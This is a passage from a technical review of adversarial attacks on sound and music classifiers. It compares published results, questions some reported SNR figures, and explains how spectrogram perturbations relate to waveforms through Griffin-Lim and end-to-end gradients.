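| CRNN | log-mel | 100% | 49.4 dB | 100% | 50.6 dB |
| GCNN | log-mel | 100% | 51.0 dB | 100% | 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet | log-mel | 99.6% | 55.4 dB | 99.6% | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet | waveform | 100% | 41.8 dB | 98.0% | 45.6 dB |

The SNRs average 50.0 dB for DeepFool and 51.1 dB for Carlini-Wagner, but the paper's summary gives 41.8 and 46.2 dB. This looks like a copying error, since 41.8 dB is exactly the figure for the waveform DenseNet. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019), a follow-up that reuses the adversarial files, gives 50 and 51.3 dB, which fits the table. At 50 dB the perturbation has about 0.3 per cent of the recording's amplitude, compared with 0.8 per cent at 41.8 dB.

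The follow-up also suggests that these success rates don't count the networks' existing errors as successes. As a control, the same group compressed the unaltered clips to high-quality MP3, and the networks gave the original label for every one. Networks with error rates of 10 to 19 per cent would not match every label on a random sample of test clips. Either the group had kept only clips that the networks classified correctly, or it counted a success only when the network's own first answer changed.

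The noise baseline is less certain. In the follow-up, white noise at 20 dB changed only 13 per cent of the labels on what seem to be the same 246 clips, and neither paper explains why this differs from the earlier result. FGSM's lead over noise is therefore between 10 and 18 percentage points, which is small for an attack that uses the network's gradients.

### Why FGSM does so badly

The success rates of 31 per cent and 99 per cent can't be compared directly because the attacks had different rules. FGSM took one step of a fixed size, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner could keep going until the label changed. For those two, a success rate near 100 per cent mostly means that the search finished, and the SNR at which it finished is more informative. DeepFool still clearly outperformed FGSM, because its perturbations were also about 30 dB quieter, or roughly 32 times smaller in amplitude.

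A factor of 32 is too large to come from the shape of the FGSM step alone. On a linear classifier, that shape would explain it only if about one input value in a thousand affected the output, and gradients with respect to a waveform are unlikely to be that sparse. The more likely reason is that the decision boundary curves, so a step 32 times too long can pass through a wrong label's region very close to the clip and land back in the correct label's region. If so, FGSM might have done better at 40 dB than at 20 dB, but Subramanian and colleagues tested it at only one level.

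The two stronger attacks also differ in how much probability the network assigns to the wrong label. After DeepFool, the new label had an average probability of 0.35 and the original label had 0.25, as expected from an attack that stops just across the decision boundary. After Carlini-Wagner, with a perturbation of about the same size, the figures were 0.71 and 0.02.

The wrong labels caused by DeepFool were concentrated on "Tearing", while those caused by Carlini-Wagner were spread more evenly, with a smaller peak at "Telephone". Subramanian and colleagues found no pairs of similar sounds that the attacks tended to make the classifier confuse, and concluded that the wrong labels have no obvious acoustic explanation.

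### Did these attacks change the waveform or the spectrogram?

The 2019 paper doesn't specify whether the attack altered the spectrograms or the underlying audio. Either is possible, since four of the five networks take log-mel spectrograms as input.

Several details suggest that the attacks perturb the waveform. The paper defines the attacked input as audio with values between −1 and 1, the usual range for samples, and it uses one SNR scale for the waveform DenseNet and the four log-mel networks. The follow-up treats the adversarial examples as 32 kHz audio files, which it compresses, resamples and adds reverberation to. A third paper from the group, *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* by Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues, shows the set-up explicitly in a diagram. The attack adds a perturbation to the raw audio, passes the sum through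 the spectrogram calculation, and sends gradients back along the same path.

The SNRs are further evidence that these attacks were end-to-end. If the attacker had changed the log-mel array and then estimated a waveform from it, the estimation would have had to undo the mel pooling and guess the phases. Those steps would almost certainly have introduced errors far larger than 0.3 per cent of the amplitude. The success rates above therefore very probably measure how easily sound can fool a spectrogram-based classifier, and are less informative about edits to the spectrogram itself.

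The two DenseNets differ mainly in their input, and fooling the waveform version took a perturbation 3 to 5 times larger in amplitude than fooling the other. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that waveform models may be more robust, though one pair of networks on one dataset is weak evidence for this.

### Targeted attacks, and SNRs that cannot be right

For the targeted attacks, Subramanian and colleagues kept six instruments: bass drum, snare drum, cello, violin, clarinet and oboe. They used six clips of each and tried to get each clip classified as each of the other five instruments, for a total of 180 attempts per network. Carlini-Wagner succeeded more often than L-BFGS, but both succeeded much less often than the untargeted attacks. When an attack worked, the network assigned the target instrument an average probability of 0.97 to 0.98.

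The L-BFGS perturbations had an average SNR of 56.2 dB. For Carlini-Wagner, the paper reports averages between 93 and 109 dB for the different pairs of instruments, about 103 dB overall, but there are good reasons to disbelieve these figures.

A 16-bit recording stores samples in steps of 1/32,768 of full scale. If a recording has a root-mean-square level of a tenth of full scale, a perturbation 105 dB below it is about one fifty-fourth of a step. Saving the altered clip as an ordinary 16-bit file would erase the perturbation from almost every sample. The attack could still exist in floating-point numbers, so rounding would make it useless in practice but doesn't rule it out.

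The untargeted results raise a more serious doubt. An untargeted attack should never need a larger perturbation than a targeted one on the same clip. Yet the untargeted version of this attack ended up at 51 dB, with perturbations nearly 400 times larger in amplitude than the targeted version's. The untargeted clips covered all 41 categories and the targeted ones only six, but the choice of instruments cannot plausibly explain a factor of 400.

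The follow-up more or less settles the matter, and 50 dB is the figure to use. It gives 50.5 dB for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack and the same figure as before for L-BFGS. The earlier values are about twice the later one. Applying the factor of 20 in the SNR formula to a ratio of powers instead of amplitudes may explain the difference, although the numbers don't match exactly.

If the cause was a doubling, the comparisons between instruments still hold. Snare drum clips needed the largest perturbations under both attacks. The instrument in the recording affected the size of the perturbation more than the attacker's choice of target did. With L-BFGS, the average SNR ranged from 51 dB for snare drum to 61 dB for bass drum, while changing the target for any one instrument moved it by less than 3 dB.

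Subramanian and colleagues had expected that changing a clip's label from cello to violin would be easier than changing it from cello to snare drum, but they report that acoustic similarity made no difference. Their L-BFGS results give the idea slight support. Cello clips needed the smallest perturbation when the target was violin, and violin clips when the target was cello, each by about 1 dB. The Carlini-Wagner results don't show the same pattern, and with six clips per instrument it could easily be chance.

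Targeted attacks can succeed much more often with a looser limit on loudness. *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* ran Carlini-Wagner with random targets against VGG13, stopping each attack when the wrong label reached a probability of 0.95, the SNR fell below 20 dB, or 5,000 steps had passed. The attack succeeded on 1,479 of 1,600 test clips, or 92 per cent, with an average SNR a little under 30 dB. These perturbations were more than 20 dB louder than those from the same attack on the same type of network described earlier, because the researchers wanted speed and didn't tune the attack for each clip. The SNR therefore depends on how much the attacker tunes the attack, as well as on how vulnerable the network is.

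### Raising the budget until the attack works

Sallo and colleagues ran a broader experiment in 2020 than any of those above. They attacked six image-recognition networks: GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet. They took pretrained versions and fine-tuned the input and output layers on sounds from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. Each input was an array of 1,568 by 768 values, holding either an STFT spectrogram or its counterpart from the wavelet transform, which uses short time slices for high frequencies and long ones for low. Half of the set-ups also included features describing the harmony of the sound. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was 64 to 72 per cent for ESC-50 and 86 to 91 per cent for UrbanSound8K.

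Sallo and colleagues ran six attacks against each network: JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, both versions of BIM, and one that estimates gradients with NES. All six succeeded in every set-up because the researchers gave each one as many steps and as large a perturbation as it needed to meet the preset criterion for success, an "AUC" above 0.9.

Any classifier that gives more than one answer will fail if the perturbation can be large enough, because the attacker can then replace a dog bark with a siren. Suppose one network can be fooled by perturbations of size 0.1 and another only by perturbations of size 10. With no limit on size, attacks on both would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the second requires perturbations a hundred times larger. A useful comparison therefore measures either the perturbation size needed to fool each network or the success rate at a fixed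 size.

The threshold is also a problem because Sallo and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.9 as a fooling rate of 90 per cent, and those are different quantities. AUC normally means the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sallo and colleagues describe theirs as the area under the curve "of the attack success" without saying what the axes are. An attack with an AUC of 0.5 might therefore fool the network half the time, or it might be no better than chance.

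The attacks reached the threshold with a reported average L2 perturbation norm of 3. Spread evenly over 1.2 million cells, that is about 0.0027 per cell. If the array were scaled from 0 to 1, this change would be less than one grey level of an 8-bit image.

#### What adversarial training bought

Sallo and colleagues then trained the networks on adversarial examples and attacked them again. They made the training examples with FGSM, because running a stronger attack at every training step would have taken too long. With the L2 norm of the perturbations capped at 3, the average AUC of the attacks was between 49 and 59 per cent. Without the cap, every attack got back above 90 per cent, but the perturbations had to be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before, depending on the network and the input. That adds 3 to 9 dB of noise, a small drawback for the attacker if the original perturbation was very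 quiet.

The networks lost more clean accuracy, with drops of between 6.9 and 29.1 in all 48 combinations of network, input and dataset. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original accuracy. In the worst case, a ResNet-18 that had been right 88.8 per cent of the time on UrbanSound8K would fall to 59.6 per cent on the first reading and 62.9 per cent on the second.

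Part of this drop may come from how Sallo and colleagues trained their networks. Adversarial training usually minimises a weighted sum of the loss on clean examples and the loss on adversarial ones. Their paper gives that sum, but then makes an assumption that leaves only the adversarial term. If they trained that way, the training no longer directly rewarded good performance on ordinary recordings, and we can infer little from the drop about adversarial training that keeps the clean term.

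### A fixed budget, with very uneven results

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras edited the log-mel array directly, with preset limits on the size of the perturbation. His network classifies city sounds as ordinary background, gunshot or car crash, and was 99.1 per cent accurate before the attacks. He normalised the input to unit variance, so the limits are in standard deviations. They ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and went up to 1 in one experiment.

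Attacks meant to cause false alarms worked well. JSMA caused background sounds to be classified as gunshots or crashes almost every time, even at the lowest strength. FGSM and PGD succeeded noticeably less often, and an L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner succeeded least often. Attacks meant to hide a real gunshot or crash mostly failed. The best of them, FGSM, succeeded about 15 per cent of the time when it could change every spectrogram cell by up to a full standard deviation.

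Ntalampiras suggests that loud, abrupt sounds are hard to smooth away. This makes sense for a spectrogram, where an attacker can fake a gunshot by adding energy to a few cells but has to remove energy from many cells at once to hide one. JSMA did mostly add energy. A single success rate for this network would be close to meaningless, because success depends almost entirely on which mistake the attacker wants.

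I would not read the 15 per cent as robustness, however.

PGD repeats the FGSM step, so it should do at least as well, but here it did worse. Success at causing false alarms also barely changed as the perturbation limit grew. Both results are common signs of poor gradients. The network was more than 99.8 per cent confident on gunshots and crashes, and at that level rounding can reduce gradients to almost nothing. Ntalampiras describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but all four methods need gradients from some network. He leaves transfer between models to future work, which suggests that the gradients came from the attacked network itself.

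### Results on newer networks

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker cannot use the network's gradients, as Alexandropoulos's black-box searches showed in 2025. Particle swarm optimisation fooled AudioCLIP, a ResNet-based network, 76 per cent of the time at an SNR of 5 dB, where the perturbation has more than half the amplitude of the recording. At 15 to 20 dB, the success rate was 40 to 50 per cent on the more vulnerable networks and below 20 per cent on the more robust ones. PaSST was more robust than AudioCLIP.

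For comparison, Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB changed 13 to 21 per cent of labels. The networks and datasets differ, but the search may contribute little to a success rate below 20 per cent at that level. A low success rate also doesn't show that PaSST would resist an attack with gradients, because a search over thousands of dimensions can fail either because the network is robust or because the search is weak.

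Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, used gradients to attack two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, with about 88 million parameters each. ConvNeXt is a recent CNN from image recognition. AudioProtoPNet uses the same layers to extract features, but classifies a recording by comparing parts of it with learned examples of each species. Both take five-second log-mel spectrograms with 256 bands as input. The networks were trained on recordings that people had aimed at a single bird, and tested on continuous recordings from unattended microphones, where several species may call at once.

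With several correct labels per clip, "the label changed" no longer works as a definition of success. Heinrich and colleagues instead measure how well the network ranks the clips for each species, as a mean average precision from 0 to 1, and compute a performance robustness score from it:

PRS = min( exp(1 − P_clean / P_attacked), 1 )

Here P_clean is the precision on unaltered clips and P_attacked is the precision under attack. A score of 1 means no loss. The scale is far from linear. A network that keeps 90 per cent of its precision scores 0.89, one that keeps half scores 0.37, and one that keeps a fifth scores 0.02. A network can therefore keep up to 16 per cent of its original precision and still have a score that rounds to zero.

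They attacked with PGD, using ten steps from one random start, under an L-infinity limit on the normalised spectrogram. The normalisation divides by 13.162. If the log-mel values are in decibels, as the size of that number suggests, the limits translate into the changes in magnitude in the second column:

| Limit ε | Largest change in magnitude | ConvNeXt, ordinary training | ConvNeXt, adversarial training | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary training | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial training |
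|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 and above | 7.9% or more | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Changing every magnitude by 1.5 per cent is enough to ruin either network's accuracy. If a waveform with the altered spectrogram exists, that change corresponds very roughly to an SNR of 36 dB, and a change of 0.15 per cent to 56 dB. DeepFool fooled much older networks at 50 dB, which lies between these two values, so newer architectures don't seem to have solved the problem.

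Adversarial training helped only slightly. When the scores are converted back, AudioProtoPNet kept about a third of its precision at ε = 0.01 after adversarial training, up from a little over a fifth. Heinrich and colleagues had trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, but the networks' performance still collapsed at 0.05. One reason may be that, like Sallo and colleagues, they used single FGSM steps in training to save time.

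The reported gains are larger against a different attack, which is designed to disrupt the network's internal representation of the clip and ignores the labels. At ε = 0.05, adversarial training raised AudioProtoPNet's score under that attack from 0.02 to 0.56. But an attacker can choose the stronger attack, which targets the labels, and the same network scored below 0.01 against it.

#### Why did clean performance go up this time?

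Adversarial training raised the average precision on unaltered recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, whereas it made every network of Sallo and colleagues worse. One obvious difference is that the training objective of Heinrich and colleagues keeps a term for clean examples. Heinrich and colleagues also point to the mismatch between training and test recordings. A network that has learned to ignore small changes in its input may perform better with unfamiliar microphones and background noise. The largest gains came on the Amazon recordings, where the mismatch was greatest, but the rank correlation between mismatch and gain over all seven test sets was only 0.43.

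The adversarial examples may not have caused the improvement. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, and the ordinary training used for comparison does not. On the validation recordings, ConvNeXt's precision rose from 0.47 to 0.53 when input perturbations in training were limited to 0.001, and to 0.56 with the best limit, 0.1. Two thirds of the gain appeared with input perturbations so small that they can hardly have affected training much. A run with perturbed weights and unperturbed inputs would separate the two effects.

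### Are spectrogram classifiers easier to fool than image classifiers?

A proper comparison of success rates on photographs and sounds would use the same attack, type of network and relative perturbation budget for both. Subramanian, Sallo, Ntalampiras, Heinrich and their colleagues all attacked only audio classifiers, so we can only roughly compare their results with those from papers on images.

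DeepFool offers the best chance of comparing image and audio classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the average length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.0027 for a network called CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, which correspond to SNRs of 51 and 54 dB. The four log-mel networks that Subramanian and colleagues attacked were fooled at 49 to 55 dB. By this measure, the two kinds of classifier were about equally easy to fool.

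The image and audio figures agree partly by luck. Pixel values are all positive, so a photograph's overall brightness counts as signal, while a waveform swings around zero. Leaving brightness out would lower the image figures by several decibels. The choice of images matters even more. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the same DeepFool paper gives a fraction of 0.2, or 14 dB, so digits differ far more from photographs than photographs do from sounds. Input size probably explains some of this difference, because tiny changes add up over more values. A digit has 784 pixels, while an ImageNet input and five seconds of audio at 32 kHz each have roughly 150,000 values.

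FGSM perturbations at about 27 to 29 dB fooled the two ImageNet networks on 90 per cent of images, but larger ones, at 20 dB, succeeded on only 31 per cent of sound events. So a single gradient step seems to work less well on audio, at least when the attacker changes the waveform and the gradient has to pass back through the spectrogram calculation. Attacks that recompute the gradient don't have this difficulty.

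GoogLeNet is the only network in this comparison that was attacked with both photographs, in the DeepFool paper, and spectrograms, by Sallo and colleagues. But Sallo and colleagues report the L2 norm of the perturbation without the norm of the original spectrogram, so even these two results cannot be put on the same scale.

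## Can an altered spectrogram be turned back into sound that still fools a classifier?

Sallo and colleagues, Ntalampiras, and Heinrich and colleagues all altered the array that the network reads and measured success on that array. Most altered arrays match no waveform, so an attacker could not upload them as sound. Kereliuk and colleagues adjusted the array after every gradient step so that it matched a waveform. Koerich and colleagues finished the attack on the spectrogram, then rebuilt the sound using the original recording's phases. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, avoided the problem by changing the waveform itself.

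### Why most altered spectrograms match no waveform

Kereliuk and colleagues used slices of 1,024 samples and a step of 512, so almost every sample belongs to two neighbouring slices. Each column of the complex STFT has values at 513 frequencies. The values at the lowest and highest frequencies are real, and the other 511 have a real and an imaginary part, so each column holds 1,024 real numbers but covers only 512 new samples. The array therefore holds two real numbers for every sample of sound, and neighbouring columns depend on each other.

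Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, call this ratio the redundancy of the transform. They call an array consistent if it is the STFT of some signal, and inconsistent otherwise. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains that the consistent arrays form a subspace with only as many dimensions as the signal has samples. A perturbation chosen cell by cell almost always moves the array out of that subspace. Photographs have no such constraint, because any pixel can take any legal value regardless of its neighbours.

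A recording of three samples, (3, 1, 2), shows the problem. Split into slices two samples long, with a step of one sample, it gives (3, 1) and (1, 2). The Fourier transform of two samples is their sum and difference, so the phase is only a plus or minus sign. The first column is (4, 2) and the second is (3, −1). The classifier receives only the magnitudes 4, 2, 3 and 1.

Suppose an attacker raises the 4 to 5. The first column now has a sum of 5 and a difference of 2, so its samples must be 3.5 and 1.5. The second column's samples must still be 1 and 2, so the middle sample would have to be both 1.5 and 1. Changing the signs doesn't help, because magnitudes of 5 and 2 always give samples of size 3.5 and 1.5, while 3 and 1 always give samples of size 2 and 1, so the two slices cannot share a sample.

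The inverse STFT averages the conflicting values, which gives the waveform (3.5, 1.25, 2). Its magnitudes are 4.75, 2.25, 3.25 and 0.75. The attacker wanted to change one cell by 1, but that cell changed by only 0.75, and each of the other three cells had an unwanted change of 0.25.

The fraction is three quarters because the array has four values for three samples. By the same reasoning, when the array has two numbers per sample, a perturbation with no special relation to the signal keeps about half of its intended size on average. Rebuilding the sound with the original phases should therefore weaken a typical attack without cancelling it. Some attacks may lose much more than half, because a classifier is trained only on consistent spectrograms. Its behaviour on inconsistent ones is therefore more or less arbitrary, and its gradient may point mostly toward changes that no sound can produce.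 Different attacks can also produce the same sound, since many arrays give the same waveform under the inverse transform, as *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026) notes. Only one of those arrays is the waveform's own STFT.

Without the phases, the constraint is looser. The classifier's array has 513 magnitudes for every 512 new samples, so a count of dimensions rules out an exact match but not a close one. The overlap can still rule out a close match. Suppose JSMA raises one cell in a silent passage. The two neighbouring columns are silent, and their slices together cover the whole of the slice between them, so the waveform there must be zero and the raised cell cannot exist. (A Hann window, which fades to zero at its edges, allows one exception, a click of a sample or two in the middle of the slice. But a click spreads over the whole frequency range instead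 of filling one cell.)

Mel pooling loosens the constraint much further. The mel arrays of Koerich and colleagues have 64 values for every 256 new samples, or four samples per value. A small change to such an array usually corresponds to some waveform, but that waveform is hard to find.

### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

The standard way to look for a waveform with given magnitudes dates from 1984. The Griffin-Lim algorithm starts with the target magnitudes and some guess at the phases, and then repeats these steps:

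1. Apply the inverse STFT, which averages out the disagreements between slices and gives a waveform.
2. Compute the STFT of that waveform, which is consistent but no longer has the target magnitudes.
3. Keep the new phases and put the target magnitudes back.

Masuyama, Ueno and Ono (2023), in *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency*, describe this as alternating between two sets, the consistent arrays and the arrays with the right magnitudes. If the sets don't overlap, which can happen with artificial magnitudes, the algorithm can only look for a waveform whose magnitudes come close. In the example above, it finishes after one round because the signs stay the same. Every further round returns (3.5, 1.25, 2), which in this case is as close as any waveform can get.

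On real signals, the algorithm often settles on a worse compromise than it has to. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) tested it on signals of 16 and 32 samples whose magnitudes were unaltered, so an exact answer existed. Even the best of ten random starts recovered the signal less reliably than a slower method did. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) warns that for artificially made magnitudes, the algorithm may not produce good audio however long it runs.

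The quality of the rebuilt sound also depends on how much the spectrogram's frames overlap. Marafioti and colleagues tested redundancies from 2 to 32 with an accelerated Griffin-Lim algorithm, and the rebuilt speech improved up to a redundancy of 8. Kereliuk's and Koerich's classifiers both use a redundancy of 2, the lowest in that test.

Marafioti and colleagues also altered spectrograms with a filter that turned down 14 frequency regions and left the 15 peaks between them unchanged. Rebuilding the sound introduced errors even with the original phases. The errors shrank when the STFT had more frequency channels, because the filter then varied less from one channel to the next. An FGSM perturbation should cause larger errors because it can change sign from one cell to the next, making it much rougher than this filter.

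### Projecting every step onto a real spectrogram

Kereliuk and colleagues built one round of Griffin-Lim into the attack. Let X₀ be the original magnitudes, X the current ones, y the label the attacker wants, and L the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step, V = X − μ · ∇L(X, y), where μ is the step size.
2. Set negative values in V to zero, attach the phases of the original recording, apply the inverse STFT, and compute the magnitudes W of the resulting waveform.
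3. Measure how far W is from X₀. If the distance d exceeds the limit ε, set ν = d/ε − 1; otherwise set ν = 0.
4. Set the new X to (W + νX₀)/(1 + ν).

The attack stops when the network's average confidence in y reaches a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of iterations.

The first step of the printed algorithm adds the gradient of L, which would make the label y less likely. An attack aimed at y has to subtract it. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes gradient descent and the attacks did reach their targets. The paper prints the same plus sign in the step that trains the network's weights, where it would make the network steadily worse.

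The second step uses only one round of Griffin-Lim, which the researchers found sufficient in practice. One round makes W valid because W comes from an actual waveform. The original phases are also a far better starting point than the random ones that *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes as the usual choice.

Steps 3 and 4 shrink the perturbation when it is too large. If W is four times as far from X₀ as the limit allows, then ν = 3 and the new X is (W + 3X₀)/4, which keeps a quarter of the perturbation and puts X exactly at the limit. This partly undoes the previous step, since an average of two valid magnitude arrays need not be valid. The error should be small if the two waveforms have nearly the same phases. The limit applies to magnitudes and ignores changes in phase, so an SNR computed this way may be somewhat higher than the SNR of the waveform.

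#### Results for the two kinds of network

The first kind of network labels each column separately, from 46 milliseconds of sound, and combines the results over the whole track. The second is a CNN that reads 100 columns at a time, or about 2.35 seconds. Kereliuk and colleagues tested both on the cleaned-up version of GTZAN and on the Latin Music Database, a private collection of 3,229 tracks in ten genres. In some experiments the attacker picked a random target label for each track. About a tenth of these labels were correct, so a perfect attack would leave an accuracy of 0.1. In other experiments the attacker always aimed for a wrong label.

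| Network | Music | Label wanted | Confidence required | SNR limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-based | GTZAN | random | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.49 | 0.12 | 23.0 dB |
| CNN | Latin | random | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| CNN | Latin | random | 0.5 | none | 0.63 | 0.28 | 11.2 dB |
| Frame-based | Latin | wrong | 0.5 | none | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
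| CNN | Latin | wrong | 0.5 | none | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

The GTZAN result is stronger than it looks because the attack targeted only the network, while the final label came from a different type of classifier. This was a random forest that used the network's internal activations, averaged over five seconds.

Kereliuk and colleagues also tried to make the frame-based network classify each of ten song excerpts as each of the ten GTZAN genres. All but one of these attempts succeeded. The perturbations averaged 34.5 dB when the attack required a confidence of 0.5, and 26.8 dB when it required 0.9.

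Fooling the CNN took perturbations about 28 dB louder, or 25 times larger in amplitude, than fooling the frame-based network on the same music. Kereliuk and colleagues conclude that CNNs are more robust to this attack, leaving the reason open, but the table supports a weaker claim. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can always turn one genre into another, so the 21 per cent of tracks that kept their correct label show that the search failed and are little evidence of the network's robustness. Without that limit, nothing in the algorithm favours small perturbations either, so a few oversized steps could account for part of the low SNR.

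Training on adversarial examples didn't help. Accuracy under attack was 0.06 instead of 0.03 for the frame-based network and stayed at 0.21 for the CNN, while accuracy on unaltered music fell to about 0.55. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed in a high-dimensional space that training on a sample of them is of little use. A simpler explanation may be that the training examples differed from the attacks. To save time, the researchers made the training examples with a single gradient step and left out the Griffin-Lim projection, so most of these examples were arrays that match no sound, whereas the attacks used arrays that do.

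### Keeping the original phase

Koerich and colleagues applied FGSM and BIM to the spectrogram without any projection. They took 21 overlapping clips from each 30-second GTZAN track and assigned the track's genre by majority vote over the network's predictions for the clips. On STFT input, BIM reduced accuracy from 75.8 to 11.6 per cent, and FGSM reduced it to 17.4 per cent. On mel input, BIM reduced accuracy from 81.9 to 12.1 per cent, and FGSM reduced it to 19.3 per cent.

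These results are for spectrogram arrays, most of which probably match no waveform. Koerich and colleagues don't report how the same network classifies the spectrogram of the rebuilt sound, which would be the most direct test of whether the attack still works after the altered spectrogram is converted to audio and back.

They did test the rebuilt sound on a second network, which takes the waveform as input. They attached the original phases to the altered STFT magnitudes and applied the inverse transform. With unaltered magnitudes this procedure is practically lossless. The rebuilt audio matched the original at more than 90 dB, and the waveform network did as well on it as on the original recordings. With altered magnitudes, the accuracy of the waveform network dropped sharply. The percentages below combine the clips of a track by adding up the network's scores:

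| Audio | Accuracy of the waveform network | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | – |
| Rebuilt after FGSM | 27.9% | 14.6 dB |
| Rebuilt after BIM | 33.4% | 20.2 dB |

BIM was the stronger attack on the spectrogram network, for which both attacks were made, but FGSM did more damage to the waveform network. The obvious explanation is loudness, because the FGSM perturbation had nearly twice the amplitude of the BIM one. FGSM would be expected to do more damage if the waveform network responds mainly to the amount of noise in the audio rather than to the particular pattern the attack computed.

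Koerich and colleagues report no control test with random noise at 14.6 and 20.2 dB, so we don't know how much of the drop in accuracy ordinary noise would have caused. Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB changed between 13 and 21 per cent of labels. BIM at about that level turned 57 per cent of the waveform network's correct answers into wrong ones, which suggests that the perturbation does more than noise would. But this is weak evidence, because the two studies used very different networks and recordings.

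The later layers of the waveform network also work on something like a spectrogram, because its first layer is a fixed bank of 32 filters that splits the sound into frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does. A perturbation computed on a spectrogram therefore has a reasonable chance of affecting this network.

#### Why the mel spectrograms would not invert

Koerich and colleagues could not run the same test with mel spectrograms because they judged the rebuilt audio too noisy to use. Even audio rebuilt from unaltered mel spectrograms had an average signal-to-noise ratio of only 8.7 dB, which means the error had 37 per cent of the recording's amplitude.

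The original phases can't be attached to a mel array, because it has 64 bands and the phases belong to 257 frequencies. The usual method first estimates the 257 magnitudes in each column and then runs Griffin-Lim to find phases for them. Masuyama and colleagues explain that the first stage limits the second, because many sets of 257 magnitudes fit the 64 known values equally well. The method picks one set for each column without regard to the neighbouring columns, so the magnitudes passed to Griffin-Lim are generally inconsistent, meaning that no sound has them.

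In their speech experiments, the two-stage method scored 3.31 with 80 mel bands and 3.82 with 160 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality on which higher is better. Better phase algorithms barely helped at 80 bands because the errors were already in the magnitudes, but estimating magnitudes and phases together raised the score to 3.68.

The SNR of 8.7 dB probably makes the rebuilt music seem worse than it was. SNR compares waveforms sample by sample, and Griffin-Lim can't recover every phase correctly. Reversing the sign of every sample, for example, leaves the spectrogram's magnitudes unchanged but gives an SNR of −6 dB. The standard deviation of nearly 12 dB shows that some clips were rebuilt far better than others.

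The high SNRs for attacked mel spectrograms, 42.7 dB for FGSM and 44.2 dB for BIM, mean little because they compare the rebuilt attacked audio with rebuilt unattacked audio, so the large error that both share cancels out. Koerich and colleagues themselves call the figures misleading. They didn't test any network on the rebuilt attacked audio, so it is unknown whether the faint remains of the perturbation could still fool one.

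Masuyama and colleagues got a better score, 3.57 with 80 bands, by using gradient descent to adjust the waveform directly until its mel spectrogram matched the target. An attacker could start this search from the original recording, which already has nearly the right magnitudes and phases. But an attacker who can pass gradients back from a mel spectrogram to the waveform doesn't need a target spectrogram, because they can use the classifier's gradients directly.

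### Attacking the waveform through the spectrogram

Prinz and Flexer put the spectrogram calculation in front of the network as an extra set of layers, so that ordinary software for training networks could compute gradients all the way back to the samples. Apart from a final normalisation, which only rescales the gradient, their input is

S[b, u] = 10 · log10 M[b, u], where M[b, u] = Σ E[b, m] · |F[m, u]|², summed over m

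Here F is the STFT, E[b, m] is the weight of frequency m in mel band b, and S is the log-mel spectrogram in decibels. The STFT is a linear operation. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) writes it as one large matrix that multiplies the waveform, so its derivatives are simply the entries of that matrix. The rest is the chain rule. The gradient first passes back through the logarithm and the mel pooling:

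G[m, u] = Σ E[b, m] · (4.34 / M[b, u]) · ∂J/∂S[b, u], summed over b

where J is the loss and 4.34 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. It then passes through the squared magnitude and the STFT to sample n:

∂J/∂x[n] = Σ G[m, u] · 2 · Re( F̄[m, u] · w[n − uH] · e^(−2πi·m(n − uH)/L) ), summed over m and u

F̄ is F with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, and the sum covers every slice that contains the sample. Prinz and Flexer used slices of 2,048 samples and a step of 512, so the sum covers four slices.

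The attack's gradient depends on the phases in F, even though the classifier never receives them, because they determine whether pushing a sample up or down will strengthen a given frequency. The formulas also divide by M, which makes quiet bands very responsive.

The three-sample recording from earlier shows both effects. Its middle sample is part of all four cells, whose values are 4, 2, 3 and −1. Raising that sample by 0.01 changes their levels by +0.022, −0.044, +0.029 and −0.087 dB, so the quietest cell changes four times as much as the loudest. Because the cells share a sample, the attacker cannot change one without changing the others. The gradient already accounts for this, so every step produces the spectrogram of an actual sound, without any projection.

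In exact digital silence, F and the gradient are both zero, so this path doesn't help. A random start, as in PGD, avoids this problem.

#### Four attacks on musical instruments

Prinz and Flexer used 799 recordings from Freesound with 12 labels, ten for instruments and two for male and female singing. Most are single notes or solo sounds, which mask a perturbation less than a full mix would. They trained a CNN on 599 recordings and attacked it on the other 200, where its accuracy was 0.835.

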